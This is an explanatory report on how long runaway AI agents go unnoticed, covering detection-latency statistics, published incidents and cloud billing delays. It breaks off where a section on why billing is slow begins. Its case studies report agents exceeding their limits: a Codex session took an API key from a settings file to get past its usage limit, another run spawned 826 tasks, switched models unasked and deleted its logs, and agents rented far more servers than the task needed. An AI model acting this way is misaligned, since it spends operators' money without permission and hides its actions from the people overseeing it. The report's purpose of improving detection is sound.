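# How long runaway AI agents go unnoticed, and how to notice them sooner

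## What is a runaway agent, and what does detection latency measure?

A runaway agent is an autonomous AI agent that keeps acting, spending or spreading when its activity no longer serves the task its operator set. Detection latency is the time from when the agent goes wrong until a person or an automatic rule recognises behaviour that calls for action. During that time, the agent often looks healthy because its calls to other services succeed and it passes the usual health checks, which test whether a program is running and responding.

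An agent is a large language model that a surrounding program calls repeatedly to carry out a task. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model reasons about the task, calls a tool such as a search engine or a database, receives the result, adds it to the record of the work so far and picks the next step. The cycle repeats until the task is complete or a limit on turns, time or money ends the run. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from start to stop, including its calls to models and tools. The agent also holds credentials, the passwords and keys that let it act in the operator's name, so a mistake that would only produce a bad paragraph in a chatbot can delete a database table or rent a server.

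An operator pays two kinds of charges while an agent works. Model providers charge per token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than an average English word, because the computing required grows with the amount of text the model reads and writes. Cloud companies charge for machines by the hour or the second, even when the machines sit idle, because nobody else can use them while they are rented. Neither charge depends on whether the work was worth doing. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program resends the accumulated record with each call, and the operator pays for it again.

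### Four kinds of runaway

The examples here are invented.

- A loop repeats the same steps without getting nearer the goal. An agent with a failing test to fix edits a file, reruns the test and undoes the edit, 3,000 times in a night.
- In a fan-out, an agent starts more agents, which start more in turn. An agent with 50 reports to summarise gives each one to a helper, and every helper recruits helpers of its own.
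- Over-provisioning means renting more than the task needs, or keeping it too long. An agent rents forty graphics processors for a one-hour calculation and leaves them on for a week.
- Activity outside the task is work that nobody asked for. An agent on an errand to compare a supplier's prices starts probing the supplier's login page for weaknesses.

Hou and colleagues wrote a program that scans the source code of agent projects for loops that can keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit. It flagged 74 cases across 6,549 public projects, and the researchers confirmed 68 of them by hand, in 47 projects. The most common pattern was unlimited retries after an error, with 17 cases, followed by unlimited tool calls, with 16. In 65 of the 68 cases, the loop could run up model charges indefinitely. The researchers did not observe any of these programs running away, and the scan misses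 agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. Popular toolkits for building agents include turn limits, but developers omit them or put them in the wrong place. For example, limiting a helper agent's turns doesn't help if an outer loop keeps restarting the helper.

Activity outside the task is a different problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classes expensive tool loops as a threat to availability, along with attacks that run up a victim's bill. It treats keeping an agent within its user's intent and its own permissions as a separate objective, called agency control. Cost telemetry, meaning any data stream that shows what an agent consumes, from live token counts to the monthly invoice, is a natural place to look for loops, fan-outs and idle machines. But it may not reveal an agent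 that leaves its task while staying within its operator's budget.

### From onset to stop

Suppose that late on a Friday, an agent merging duplicate customer records gets stuck repeating one query, at a cost of $40 an hour.

| Stage | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Friday 22:00 | The agent starts repeating a query that cannot succeed |
| First trace in a data source | Friday 22:00 | The model provider logs the first needless call |
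| Data available to a rule | Saturday 02:00 | Usage records reach the operator's monitoring system |
| Rule fires | Saturday 06:00 | A check that runs every six hours finds high spending and sends an email |
| Person told | Saturday 09:30 | The engineer on duty opens the email |
| Person recognises the problem | Monday 10:00 | A colleague opens the log and finds the same query 40,000 times |
| Agent stopped | Monday 10:20 | The colleague revokes the agent's key |

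Alarm delay is the time from onset to the first automatic alert, whether or not anyone acts on it. Here it is eight hours. Detection latency is the time from onset to recognition, here 60 hours. Time to stop is the time from recognition until the agent can no longer act, here 20 minutes.

Most of the 60 hours resulted from one decision at 09:35 on Saturday, when the engineer mistook the spending for a weekend batch job and closed the alert. The alarm delay had ended when the alert went out, but detection latency kept growing for two more days because nobody had recognised a runaway. If the engineer had opened the log that morning, the episode would have cost about $480 instead of about $2,400. An earlier alert would not have helped much if the engineer had made the same guess. People who receive many alerts that need no action easily make such guesses, and engineers call the resulting slowness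 "alert fatigue".

Alarms and detection can also occur separately in real cases. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documented failures in a personal-assistant agent system over eight weeks. One fault produced error messages for two days, but none of them mentioned its cause, an exhausted quota. People reading the system's output also found roughly 70% of its silent failures while the automatic checks kept passing. A runaway found this way has a detection latency but no alarm delay, because no alarm went off.

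How soon a person notices an alert also depends on how it is sent. A page interrupts someone immediately, at any hour, while a ticket waits for working hours. The Saturday email worked like a ticket. Other rules can act without waiting for a person. A circuit breaker is a rule outside the agent that halts it when a condition holds. A hard cap blocks further consumption once the agent reaches a limit, whereas a softer limit only sends a notice. With either a circuit breaker or a hard cap, alarm, recognition and stop can happen within moments of each other.

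Onset is the least certain point on the timeline. A second try at a failed query is ordinary behaviour, and perhaps a tenth is too. Investigators usually decide afterwards, from logs, when the runaway began. In *Rethinking Reliability*, Nash (2022) draws on a public database of almost 10,000 software incident reports and calls duration fuzzy on both ends, because somebody has to decide when an incident started and when it was over.

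Published detection times are hard to compare because they start and end at different points. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) defines time to detect as the time from onset to detection, during which the system is degraded and no alert has gone out. By that definition, the Friday runaway took eight hours to detect. *AIR* (2026), which describes a system for handling agent incidents automatically, reports a "check time" that begins only when a rule triggers. A short check time is useful, but it excludes everything that happened before the trigger.

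Running checks on a schedule also delays detection. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026) splits the delay in delivering software fixes into the wait for the next release window and the number of further windows that the fix misses. The same calculation applies to a monitoring rule that runs at intervals. A daily check adds up to 24 hours, 12 on average, plus another day each time it runs before enough evidence has built up. Wu (2026) built a daily check for fabricated output and reports in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* that it re-examines known failure patterns within 24 hours. That figure comes from the check's schedule, and its actual latency has not yet been measured because it flagged nothing in 12 days of live operation.

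### What an hour of delay costs

If a runaway spends at a constant rate r, the loss is r × T, where T is detection latency plus time to stop. Halving T halves the loss. Forty idle processors behave like this, and so does a loop whose passes all cost the same. (Engineers often express r relative to plan, as a burn rate: how many times faster than planned a budget is being used up.)

Many loops use more tokens with each pass. In one program that Hou and colleagues examined, every pass appends the latest tool call to the message history and sends the longer history back to the model. If each pass adds 2,000 tokens, the model has processed about 10 million tokens after 100 passes and about 40 million after 200. Stopping such a loop in half the time therefore saves about three quarters of the tokens, as long as the history still fits in the model's context window.

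Fan-outs can be far worse. Let spending start at $10 an hour and double every hour. The total after T hours is

loss = (10 / ln 2) × (2^T − 1) dollars.

The loss is about $909 after 6 hours and about $59,000 after 12, so halving the time cuts the loss 65-fold. Half the money is lost in the final hour, so an operator who steps in at 11 hours instead of 12 saves about $29,500. The first hour costs only $14. A real fan-out eventually reaches a quota or a spending limit and stops doubling. The loss then grows at a constant rate again, but a very high one.

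When an agent acts outside its task, there may be no ongoing rate of damage to multiply by detection latency. An agent that deletes the wrong database does all its damage in the first minute, and detection latency then measures how long the operator is unaware of it.

### Summarising latency over many runaways

The customary summary is an average, the mean time to detect (MTTD), with mean time to recovery (MTTR) next to it. Averages work badly here because most incidents are short and a few are enormous. Brooker (2026), in *Meet Alice. Alice is impatient*, an essay by an engineer at Amazon Web Services, takes a service where half of all outages end within 30 minutes and one in a hundred lasts ten hours or more. Its mean outage is just over an hour. Its customers, Brooker calculates, experience something like six hours. Six hours is the average weighted by length, E[X²]/E[X]: pick a random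 minute of downtime, and the outage it belongs to lasts that long on average. (The wait still ahead at that minute is half as much.)

Financial losses are weighted the same way. If runaways had Brooker's distribution of durations and all spent money at the same constant rate, the longest 5% would account for about 36% of the loss and the longest quarter for about 73%. This is a reason to report both the median, which describes the typical runaway, and a high percentile such as the 90th or 99th. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) gives the 50th and 75th percentiles for detection, diagnosis and mitigation separately, on the grounds that these are more useful day to day than extreme outliers. That may be right for a team running a busy service, but outliers account for much of the loss from runaway agents.

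Some runaways have no detection time because the run crashes or exhausts its credit before anyone recognises it, and an audit finds it weeks later. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, meaning that the latency is known only to exceed the time the run lasted. *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis* (2026) treats missed alarms this way, applying the Kaplan–Meier estimate that medical researchers use for patients who are still alive when a trial ends. Counting a censored case as a detection makes the detector look faster than it is, while dropping the case discards the hours during which the runaway is known to have gone unnoticed.

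Leaving out runaways that ended unnoticed can make the median detection latency too short, as five invented cases show. People noticed three of them, after 1, 3 and 8 hours. One crashed unnoticed after 2 hours and another ran out of credit unnoticed after 20. Without those two, the median is 3 hours. The Kaplan–Meier method includes them until they end. At each detection, it calculates the share of runs still under observation that stayed undetected, which is 4/5 at 1 hour, 2/3 at 3 hours and 1/2 at 8 hours. Multiplying these together gives an overall undetected share of 80%, then 53%, then 27%. It falls below half at 8 hours, so the median is 8 hours. The method assumes that whatever ended a run had nothing to do with how noticeable it was, which is doubtful for an agent that used up its credit.

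The same correction changes how to interpret published results. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested a check on tool results that caught 46% of deliberately corrupted inputs, and 215 of the 218 catches came within one step of onset. The median latency among the catches is therefore at most one step, but there is no median across all the corrupted inputs because more than half went uncaught. Latency means little without recall, the share of real problems that raise an alert. (Precision is the share of alerts that are real.) Runaways that nobody ever finds are missing from the records, as Wu concedes about failures that are still silent, and no formula can recover them. Planting runaways on purpose avoids this problem because the tester knows when each one began.

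Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, also question the use of mean times. *Incident Metrics in SRE* (Davidovič, 2021) asks whether such an average can show that a team has improved. As Nash (2022) describes the method in *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*, Davidovič, a Google engineer, took incident durations from Google and from other companies' status pages, divided them in half at random, shortened the incidents in one half and compared the two means, then repeated this many times. Although every trial included a real improvement, the mean got longer in about a third of them. The samples were not small. Nash reproduces the report's data on three companies, which had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents. Davidovič concludes that these statistics are unsuitable for making decisions or analyzing trends.

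In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash repeated the experiment on about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies, simulating an improvement by cutting every duration by 10%. Many trials showed durations getting worse, and many others showed an improvement much larger than 10%. The results for one company with thousands of incidents were closer to 10%, but even they were sometimes wrong.

A rough calculation shows why. In Brooker's example, the standard deviation is about twice the mean. With 100 incidents in each half, the difference between the two means has a standard error of about 28% of the mean, so a true 10% improvement would look like a worsening in more than a third of comparisons. Getting the direction right 95% of the time takes around 2,000 incidents in each half.

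Nash doubts that the median can reveal a trend either, and found no correlation between how long incidents lasted and how severe they were. The doubt about trends applies fully to runaways, since few operators will have more than a handful to compare. The finding about severity applies less, because a runaway that keeps spending money does more harm the longer it runs. By contrast, one company in Nash's data worked for 116 hours on an incident that only involved updating some logs and worried nobody.

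Timing each stage separately is still useful. The Chief I/O's *How to Analyze Incidents Better with the Right Metrics* quotes Davidovič's warning that a team improving one step will understand the effect less well if it averages in all the others. If the operator in the Friday example gets usage data after one hour instead of four, the midnight check catches the loop and alarm delay drops from eight hours to two. But if the engineer still closes the email on Saturday morning, detection latency stays at 60 hours, and a team that tracked only that number would conclude that the faster data was a waste of money. *Service Health Engineering for Distributed Systems* (2026) keeps mean time to detect as a diagnostic, but pairs it with a record of whether each problem was discovered through telemetry or a customer's call to support.

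## How long have runaway agents gone unnoticed?

Published accounts of runaway agents give durations from under an hour to 11 days. The cases with the best evidence lasted about a day or less. The 11-day case is the one people retell most often, but its figures are inconsistent. None of the accounts attributes the discovery to an automatic alert. In those that explain how the runaway was discovered, somebody usually noticed the spending from a card charge, an invoice or a usage dashboard.

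Most accounts report only how long the agent ran. If someone stopped the agent, that time includes both the detection latency and the time it took to stop the agent. If the agent finished by itself and its operator discovered the charges later, the detection latency was longer than the run.

### The $47,000 loop

In 2025 a company called GetOnStack ran four agents to help users research market data. According to ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025), one agent asked another for help, the other asked for clarification, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange. The loop went on for 11 days, and the company put its total cost at $47,000.

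According to Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, the story first appeared on Medium, and the news site Tech Startups picked it up in November 2025. The Medium article describes the system only as four agents built with LangChain, a popular toolkit. Later versions added details: Tech Startups gives the agents separate roles in research, analysis, verification and summary, and in Anhaia's version the verifier keeps asking the analyser to clarify "section 3.2". GetOnStack had a reason to tell the story because it was developing a platform to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that the piece is promotional.

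The versions disagree about how the team discovered the problem. Anhaia writes that the team learned of it when the monthly invoice arrived. In ZenML's summary, the team identified the loop and stopped it in the fourth week. In Data Party THU's first-person version, *What $47,000 Taught Us About Deploying Multi‑Agent AI Systems*, the team watched the bill climb from week to week before shutting the agents down. If so, the team knew about the spending well before it understood the cause, like the engineer who mistook the Friday runaway for a batch job.

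A bigger problem is that the reported costs are inconsistent. The accounts give weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658. That leaves $21,342 of the $47,000 unexplained, and the weekly figures cover four weeks instead of 11 days.

Part of this can be reconciled. An 11-day loop that ended with the fourth week would have started about halfway through the third. Those two weeks cost $24,640 together, so on these figures the loop cost at most that much. The split between the weeks is also plausible. A loop with a constant hourly cost would spend 1.75 times as much in its last seven days as in its first four. If the hourly cost rose steadily from zero, the ratio would be about 6.6. The reported ratio is 2.9, which would fit a loop whose hourly cost rose as the conversation grew, then levelled off once the conversation filled the model's context window.

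But spending rose sevenfold between the first week and the second, before an 11-day loop could have started. ZenML says the team stopped the loop in week four, although a fifth week at a slightly higher rate would account for the missing $21,342.

The only remaining evidence is GetOnStack's own claim that two of its agents were stuck in a conversation loop for more than a week, which cost tens of thousands of dollars. Over 11 days (264 hours), that is between $93 and $178 an hour, depending on which reported total is correct. The run may have lasted 11 days, but that figure is doubtful as a detection time because the accounts disagree on when anyone recognised the problem.

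### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a network that hobbyists run to practise the routing technology behind the internet. On 9 May 2026, an agent calling itself JertLinc3522 asked the network's administrators to register it so that it could connect and index the network. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026), published four days later, describes what happened from the network's side.

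The agent had its operator's credentials for Amazon Web Services (AWS). InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* reports that the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus supporting services, to scan DN42, a network whose members mostly use small rented machines. It then applied its setup template repeatedly, duplicating the whole installation each time. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have run the scan. AWS charged the operator $6,531.30 and later reduced the bill to $1,894.

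Lan Tian writes that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours. At the original price, it cost the operator about $272 an hour. InfoQ reports that the operator noticed when the charge reached their card, but Lan Tian's post describes the shutdown before the bill, so the charge may have come after the decision to stop. Lan Tian watched the agent's behaviour directly, but an outsider can learn the size of a bill only from the operator.

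Other people had noticed the agent much sooner. At 08:47 on 9 May a participant pointed it out in the DN42 chat channel, and by 10:08 another was remarking that such agents still need a person to babysit them. At that point they had seen only a clumsy registration request, the operator would be paying the bill, and they had no way to switch the agent off. Some played with it instead. Lan Tian's post has sections on gaslighting the agent, wasting its AWS traffic and trying "tarpits", traps that feed an automated visitor endless text. Noticing a runaway agent does little to limit the loss unless the bystander can reach the operator and wants to.

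The operator's AWS key was due to expire the following week, but that would not have helped much, because servers that are already running stay on after the key expires. Seven days at the same rate would have cost about $46,000.

InfoQ discusses this case alongside that of a three-person agency that AWS charged $14,000 in one day. Attackers had stolen the agency's access keys and used them to run AI models. The agency also found out late, but no agent of its own had malfunctioned, so I don't count its case as a runaway agent.

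### Smaller cases with first-hand records

The most thoroughly documented case cost much less. In July 2026 a developer divided a large image and video analysis job among ten sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran on a subscription with a usage limit. When one session reached the limit, it wrote scripts that took an access key from a settings file in the working folder and sent the remaining work to OpenAI's pay-per-use service. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) reports, from the billing export, 1,917 requests and 62.2 million tokens on 19 July, at a cost of about $453. The session also ran up charges with Google, but the developer's own product used the same Google key, so nobody can separate the session's charges from the product's.

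This runaway is borderline because the session was still doing its assigned work competently, but it was spending money its operator had never meant to spend.

dev112 found the charges on the billing dashboard. Codex's own request log contained none of them, because the scripts ran as separate programs. Anyone watching only that log would have seen a session that had reached its limit. There were also spending alerts at 80% and 100% of a $600 monthly limit, and July still closed at $812.47. The post gives no time of discovery, so the day of spending is the length of the run and says nothing about detection latency.

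The bill is consistent with the token counts in the export. *GPT-5.6 Sol Rewrote Its Own Inference Stack* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the session's model at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 56.3 million input tokens and 5.9 million output tokens would cost about $459. This is only a rough check, because the bill attributes the charges to the older GPT-5.5.

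Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, also found a loss on a dashboard. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, reports that Jenkins was at dinner when he checked his AI usage and saw that a weekend of coding had cost $1,000. His prepaid wallet refilled by $1,000 whenever it ran out, so the agent never stopped for lack of credit. Jenkins attributes the waste partly to the agent's mistakes and partly to his own habit of encouraging it as the conversation drifted. The agent therefore wasted at most $1,000, and the interview doesn't establish when the useful work ended.

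Two more users published records from their own machines. Chronicle, a background feature of the Codex desktop app, writes summaries of a user's recent activity. A label in its files suggests one summary every ten minutes. *Codex Chronicle generated 572 background summaries overnight and consumed quota* (2026) lists one a minute from midnight until about 09:30 on 14 May 2026, Beijing time. The user lost subscription quota but gives no dollar figure. The fault lasted at least nine and a half hours and may have begun earlier, because the tally covers only one calendar day and the summaries were already arriving every minute at 00:00.

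In *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user describes about 20 hours of continuous activity in late July 2026 that should have produced images but produced none. One session made 2,056 calls in 15.7 hours, or one every 27 seconds. The logs contained no error about access, quotas, rate limits or image generation. The user did see symptoms, including lag, a blank screen and a request to log in again. These look like ordinary software problems, and a person could easily put up with them for hours without suspecting that the agent was making no progress.

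### Bigger losses on thinner evidence

The fastest loss on record came from an agent that a global financial company used to resolve discrepancies in its accounts. When the agent came across a corrupted empty value, the tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the record. In under an hour it made more than 15,000 paid calls, ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live transactions. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) takes the case from Help Net Security's coverage of a report by Google Cloud and its security firm Mandiant.

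That works out at about $3.33 a call and more than four calls a second. If these were calls to a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's input price, each would have contained about 670,000 tokens, the length of several novels. At that pace, many of these very long requests would have had to run at the same time. The agent may instead have been calling another expensive service, since Churchill specifies only "high-cost" calls. Churchill does not name the company or explain who or what caught the agent. The disrupted transactions could have led to the quick discovery, in which case cost monitoring played no part in it.

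The largest claimed loss, an estimated $78,000, comes from a Codex run on 10 July 2026. The user had asked for a check of one module's user interface. In *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, Cross (2026) reports that the agent created 826 child tasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, extended the job to servers, login systems, audits and release work, and deleted most of its own logs. Cross does not name the user or say how long the agent kept creating tasks. The case became public on 26 September, 78 days after the run. That interval includes the time the user took to notice, investigate and decide to publish, so it is a very loose upper limit on how long the problem went unnoticed.

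The estimate is also hard to reconcile with the token count. Cross reports that 104 of the 826 tasks recorded a total of about 147.9 billion tokens. At GPT-5.6 Sol's input price of $5 per million, which Vaughan lists as unchanged that month, those tasks alone would have cost about $740,000. For the total to be $78,000, the average price can't have been above 53 cents per million tokens, compared with about $7.28 per million in dev112's session.

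A discount could explain much of the difference. Model providers often charge far less for text they have recently processed and cached, and agents resend the same history with each call. If nearly all the tokens were repeats at a tenth of the list price, the 104 tasks would have cost about $74,000, but that leaves only $4,000 of the $78,000 for the other 722. The counters on the user's machine may also have counted some tokens more than once. Without an invoice, the $78,000 is best treated as a guess at the scale of the loss.

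### The incidents side by side

Loss per hour in the table is the reported loss divided by the length of the run.

| Incident | Kind of runaway | Duration | Loss | Loss per hour | Who or what noticed | Quality of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-research agents, 2025 | Loop | 11 days | $47,000 claimed, $25,658 itemised | $93 to $178 | The team, from an invoice or a rising bill | First-hand origin, from a company selling a remedy; inconsistent figures |
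| DN42 scan, May 2026 | Over-provisioning | About 24 hours | $6,531.30, reduced to $1,894 | $272 before the reduction | The operator, from a card charge according to InfoQ; outsiders saw the agent earlier | Good for behaviour: Lan Tian was an eyewitness. Second-hand for the bill |
| Accounting agent, reported 2026 | Loop | Under an hour | About $50,000 | Over $50,000 | Not stated | Third-hand, unnamed company |
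| Codex interface check, July 2026 | Fan-out | Not stated | $78,000 estimated | Unknown | Not stated | One news report, no invoice |
| Codex scripts, July 2026 | Unsanctioned spending on the task | Within one day | About $453, plus Google charges | At least $19 | The developer, on a billing dashboard | First-hand, with billing export |
| Maxio weekend, 2026 | Drifting session | Within a weekend | Up to $1,000 | Unknown | The user, on a usage dashboard | First-hand interview |
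| Chronicle summaries, May 2026 | Loop | At least 9.5 hours | Subscription quota | No dollar figure | The user, by means not stated | First-hand, with hourly counts |
| Image sessions, July 2026 | Loop | About 20 hours | No dollar figure | No dollar figure | The user, who saw lag and a blank screen | First-hand, with log counts |

By their headline figures, the accounting agent and the market-research loop lost similar amounts, the first in under an hour and the second in 11 days. This is what would happen if people tended to notice a runaway agent once its losses reached some amount L. An agent that spends r dollars an hour would then go unnoticed for about L/r hours. If L were $1,000, people would notice the DN42 agent in under four hours, while a loop costing $2 an hour would go unnoticed for 500 hours, or about three weeks.

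The actual DN42 operator took a day, probably in part because AWS's billing figures can arrive up to 24 hours late. At $50,000 an hour, the accounting agent would have passed $1,000 in 72 seconds, long before those figures could show it. So the rule of thumb probably works better for slow runaways than for fast ones. A short run also doesn't prove that the operator was attentive, because fast spending attracts attention.

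### The runaways that nobody publishes

We can't estimate a typical detection latency from these eight incidents, mainly because people write about a runaway agent when it is expensive or funny, or when they have something to sell. Lan Tian, for example, filed the DN42 post under "Fun". People rarely write about a loop that wastes $20 overnight.

An invented example shows how strong this selection can be. Suppose 1,000 agents run away in a year, of which 900 cost $20 each, 90 cost $500 each and 10 cost $10,000 each. Suppose operators publish one in 1,000 of the $20 cases, one in 100 of the $500 cases and three in ten of the $10,000 cases. On average, readers will hear of about five runaways, three of them from the $10,000 group. The median published loss is then likely to be $10,000, although the median across all 1,000 runaways is $20.

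The effect on duration is less clear. Other things being equal, long runs cost more, so they are more likely to reach the public, while a loop that a turn limit ends after two minutes leaves nothing to report. Both make published runaways longer than ordinary ones. But cheap, slow runaways that nobody ever finds can last for weeks. The table therefore probably omits many very short cases and some much longer ones, and there is no good basis for estimating how many of either.

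There are some hints that many cases go unpublished. Cross reports that abnormal credit consumption by Codex in June 2026 led OpenAI to reset its users' limits three times. Lichtenberg cites a survey by the security company WitnessAI in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI initiatives had gone over budget in the past year. Most of those overruns may have come from ordinary bad planning rather than runaway agents, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

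Calculating how often agents run away would require a count of all runs, including the uneventful ones. Studies of agents in regular use come closer to providing that count than accounts of incidents do. *SPOQ* (Carbowitz and Kumar, 2026) describes a method for coordinating several coding agents and reports on its use across 17 software projects, with 1,822 completed tasks. A runaway that somebody kills halfway may never become a completed task, so such runs would have to be added to this total before it could serve as the denominator for a runaway rate.

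### A comparison with network intruders

Computer security has much more data on a similar question, which is how long an intruder spends in a network before anyone detects it. Investigators call this "dwell time". *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives a global median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 days. The median was 122 days for espionage, and also for North Koreans who obtain IT jobs under false pretences. The victim organisation found the first evidence itself in 52% of investigations and learned of the intrusion from outside in the rest.

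The 11-day loop is only loosely comparable to the 14-day median, because intruders usually try to hide and most of the agents in the table did not. The Codex agent that deleted its logs is an exception, and OpenAI agents reportedly concealed their activity when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the same year. A runaway agent that spends money also produces a bill that somebody will eventually see, while an intruder who copies files may never produce anything similar.

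Mandiant's sample is also selective, since it includes only intrusions serious enough to bring in professional investigators. The median also depends on the mix of cases. Mandiant (2026) connects the rise to 14 days with the number of long, well-hidden intrusions it handled that year. If five intrusions last 2, 6, 11, 40 and 150 days, their median is 11 days. Adding two espionage cases of 120 and 300 days raises the median to 40, although the first five victims were no slower to detect their intrusions. With only eight runaways to compare, one more long case could have a similar effect.

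Kutscher describes intrusions that lasted nearly 400 days at organisations that kept their logs for 90 days, so the evidence of how and when the intruder got in was gone by the time anyone looked. An operator who finds a slow runaway agent after several months may likewise be unable to tell when it began.

The intrusion data are most relevant to agents that leave their task without spending much. Such an agent uses valid credentials and would not cause the kind of card charge that exposed the DN42 agent. Two weeks is probably a better guess than one day for how long it would go unnoticed. If it also covers its tracks, the 122-day figure for espionage may be the closer comparison.

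## Why do cloud bills reveal a runaway so late?

The DN42 operator apparently learned of the runaway from a card charge about a day after it began, and a budget alert might not have arrived sooner. Cloud providers' alerts rely on billing systems built mainly to produce a correct monthly invoice. According to the providers' own schedules, an alert can come one or two days after the spending. Companies that sell access to AI models count tokens on every request, so they can react much faster, and in 2026 several added limits that block further spending.

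### From a rented server to an email

Suppose an agent rents a server at 14:00. The cloud service that runs the server records how long it stays on and sends the readings to the billing system. The billing system adds up each account's readings, applies the customer's prices and discounts, and exports the priced records to cost reports. A budget tool then reads the new total and sends an email if it exceeds a threshold.

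A charge can be delayed at every step. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud, some costs appear sooner than others because each service sends its usage readings at its own intervals, according to Microsoft's *Understand Cost Management data*. Microsoft updates its estimate of the month's charges six times a day, so a reading that just misses one update isn't included until the next, about four hours later. Microsoft also divides shared costs among the customer's departments before it sends budget alerts.

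Third-party cost-reporting tools can add another day. CloudHealth processes AWS data nightly, so the latest full day of costs its users can see is two days old, according to Broadcom's *AWS cost data 48 hours behind*.

### The published schedules

The schedules in this table come from AWS, Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* and *Manage spend cap budgets*, and Microsoft's *Tutorial*.

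| Provider | Age of cost data | Budget checks | At the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | At least one refresh a day | Up to three a day, usually 8–12 hours apart | A notice, plus an automatic action if the customer has set one up |
| Google Cloud | Usually within a day, sometimes more than 24 hours | No interval stated for emails; several status messages a day for customers' own programs | A notice, plus whatever the customer's program does |
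| Azure | 8–24 hours | Every 24 hours, with an email normally within an hour | A notice, plus an automatic action if the customer has set one up |

On Azure these delays add up to between 8 and 49 hours. Prasad's *Budget evaluated spend* describes a budget that still showed £99.78 a couple of days after actual spending passed £100. The accepted answer was that budgets usually take 24 to 48 hours to catch up. Microsoft's *Azure Cost Management updates* (2019) gave shorter times of 8 to 12 hours for the data and another four for processing alerts. The system may have slowed since then, or Microsoft may have become more cautious about what it puts in writing.

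Other rules can delay or suppress an alert. AWS sends an alert about actual spending only once per budget period, so if the engineer in the Friday example had dismissed it, AWS would not have sent it again that period. AWS can also send an alert when it forecasts that spending will exceed the budget, but it first needs about five weeks of usage data, which a new account doesn't have. By default, Google Cloud subtracts discounts and credits before it compares spending with the threshold, so a start-up with $5,000 of promotional credit could lose most of it to a runaway agent without getting an email.

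### When an alert could have reached the DN42 operator

Kelly, who writes for a company that sells controls for agents, points out that no outsider knows whether the DN42 operator had set up a budget alert. If there had been one at $100, the agent would have crossed that threshold after 22 minutes, at about $272 an hour. The table adds the two delays in AWS's schedule, assuming that billing data can be up to 24 hours old and that the agent keeps running until the alert arrives.

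| Case | Age of data | Wait for next check | Alert arrives after | Spent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | None | None | 22 minutes | $100 |
| Middle | 12 hours | 4 hours | 16.4 hours | About $4,450 |
| Worst, with checks 8 hours apart | 24 hours | 8 hours | 32.4 hours | About $8,800 |
| Worst, with checks 12 hours apart | 24 hours | 12 hours | 36.4 hours | About $9,900 |

The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, so in both worst cases the email would have arrived after the agent had stopped. If checks run every eight hours and each delay is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and its maximum, the email would have arrived before the shutdown about four times in five. On Azure's schedule, the worst case is 49 hours and about $13,400.

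These figures are rough. AWS updates budgets when it refreshes its billing data, so the two delays may overlap, and the worst case would then be about 24 hours and $6,600. But some AWS costs take longer than 24 hours to appear, according to AWS documentation quoted in *How long does AWS Cost Explorer take to update all data*. The agent also kept duplicating its installation, so it probably spent less than $272 an hour at first and more later.

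Lowering the alert threshold from $100 to $10 would hardly have helped, because the alert would have come only 20 minutes earlier when the delay was many hours.

Automatic actions rely on the same late data. AWS can respond to a crossed threshold by denying the account permission to create anything new, which would have prevented further duplicates but left the DN42 servers running. It can also stop servers, but if they belong to a group that AWS automatically keeps at a set size, AWS starts replacements unless a second action removes the permission to do so. On Azure, Microsoft's *Manage costs with budgets* gives the example of a $1,000 monthly budget that shuts down a group's virtual machines when spending reaches 80%.

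### The $14,000 day

The case of the agency with the stolen keys shows how much can be spent before it appears in billing data. The agency normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. According to InfoQ, it had experimented with a chatbot on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. It expected a bill under $100 because the chatbot was meant to use Haiku, a cheaper Anthropic model. Attackers took the access keys from one of the agency's servers and used them to run Claude models.

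Two defaults made this worse, according to Tobias Schmidt, the AWS consultant who described the incident. The keys gave full access to Bedrock, and every model was available from the start because in 2025 AWS had removed the switch customers used to enable models.

The agency spent about 28,000 times its usual daily amount, so a simple threshold on recent data would have been enough to detect the problem. At an even pace of $583 an hour, spending would have crossed a $50 threshold in about five minutes. But AWS's schedule allows an alert to arrive more than 30 hours after spending crosses the threshold, and by then the episode was over. InfoQ's report doesn't mention a budget alert on the agency's account, so the case shows how much spending the delay allows, not that an alert failed.

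One person who discussed the case with Schmidt pointed out that a budget action could take hours to block the keys, long enough for the attackers to spend the entire $14,000. Magnus Eriksson, a former AWS employee, called for billing that is at least "semi realtime". AWS's audit log is faster than its billing data, recording a model call or a server launch within minutes.

### Why billing is slow

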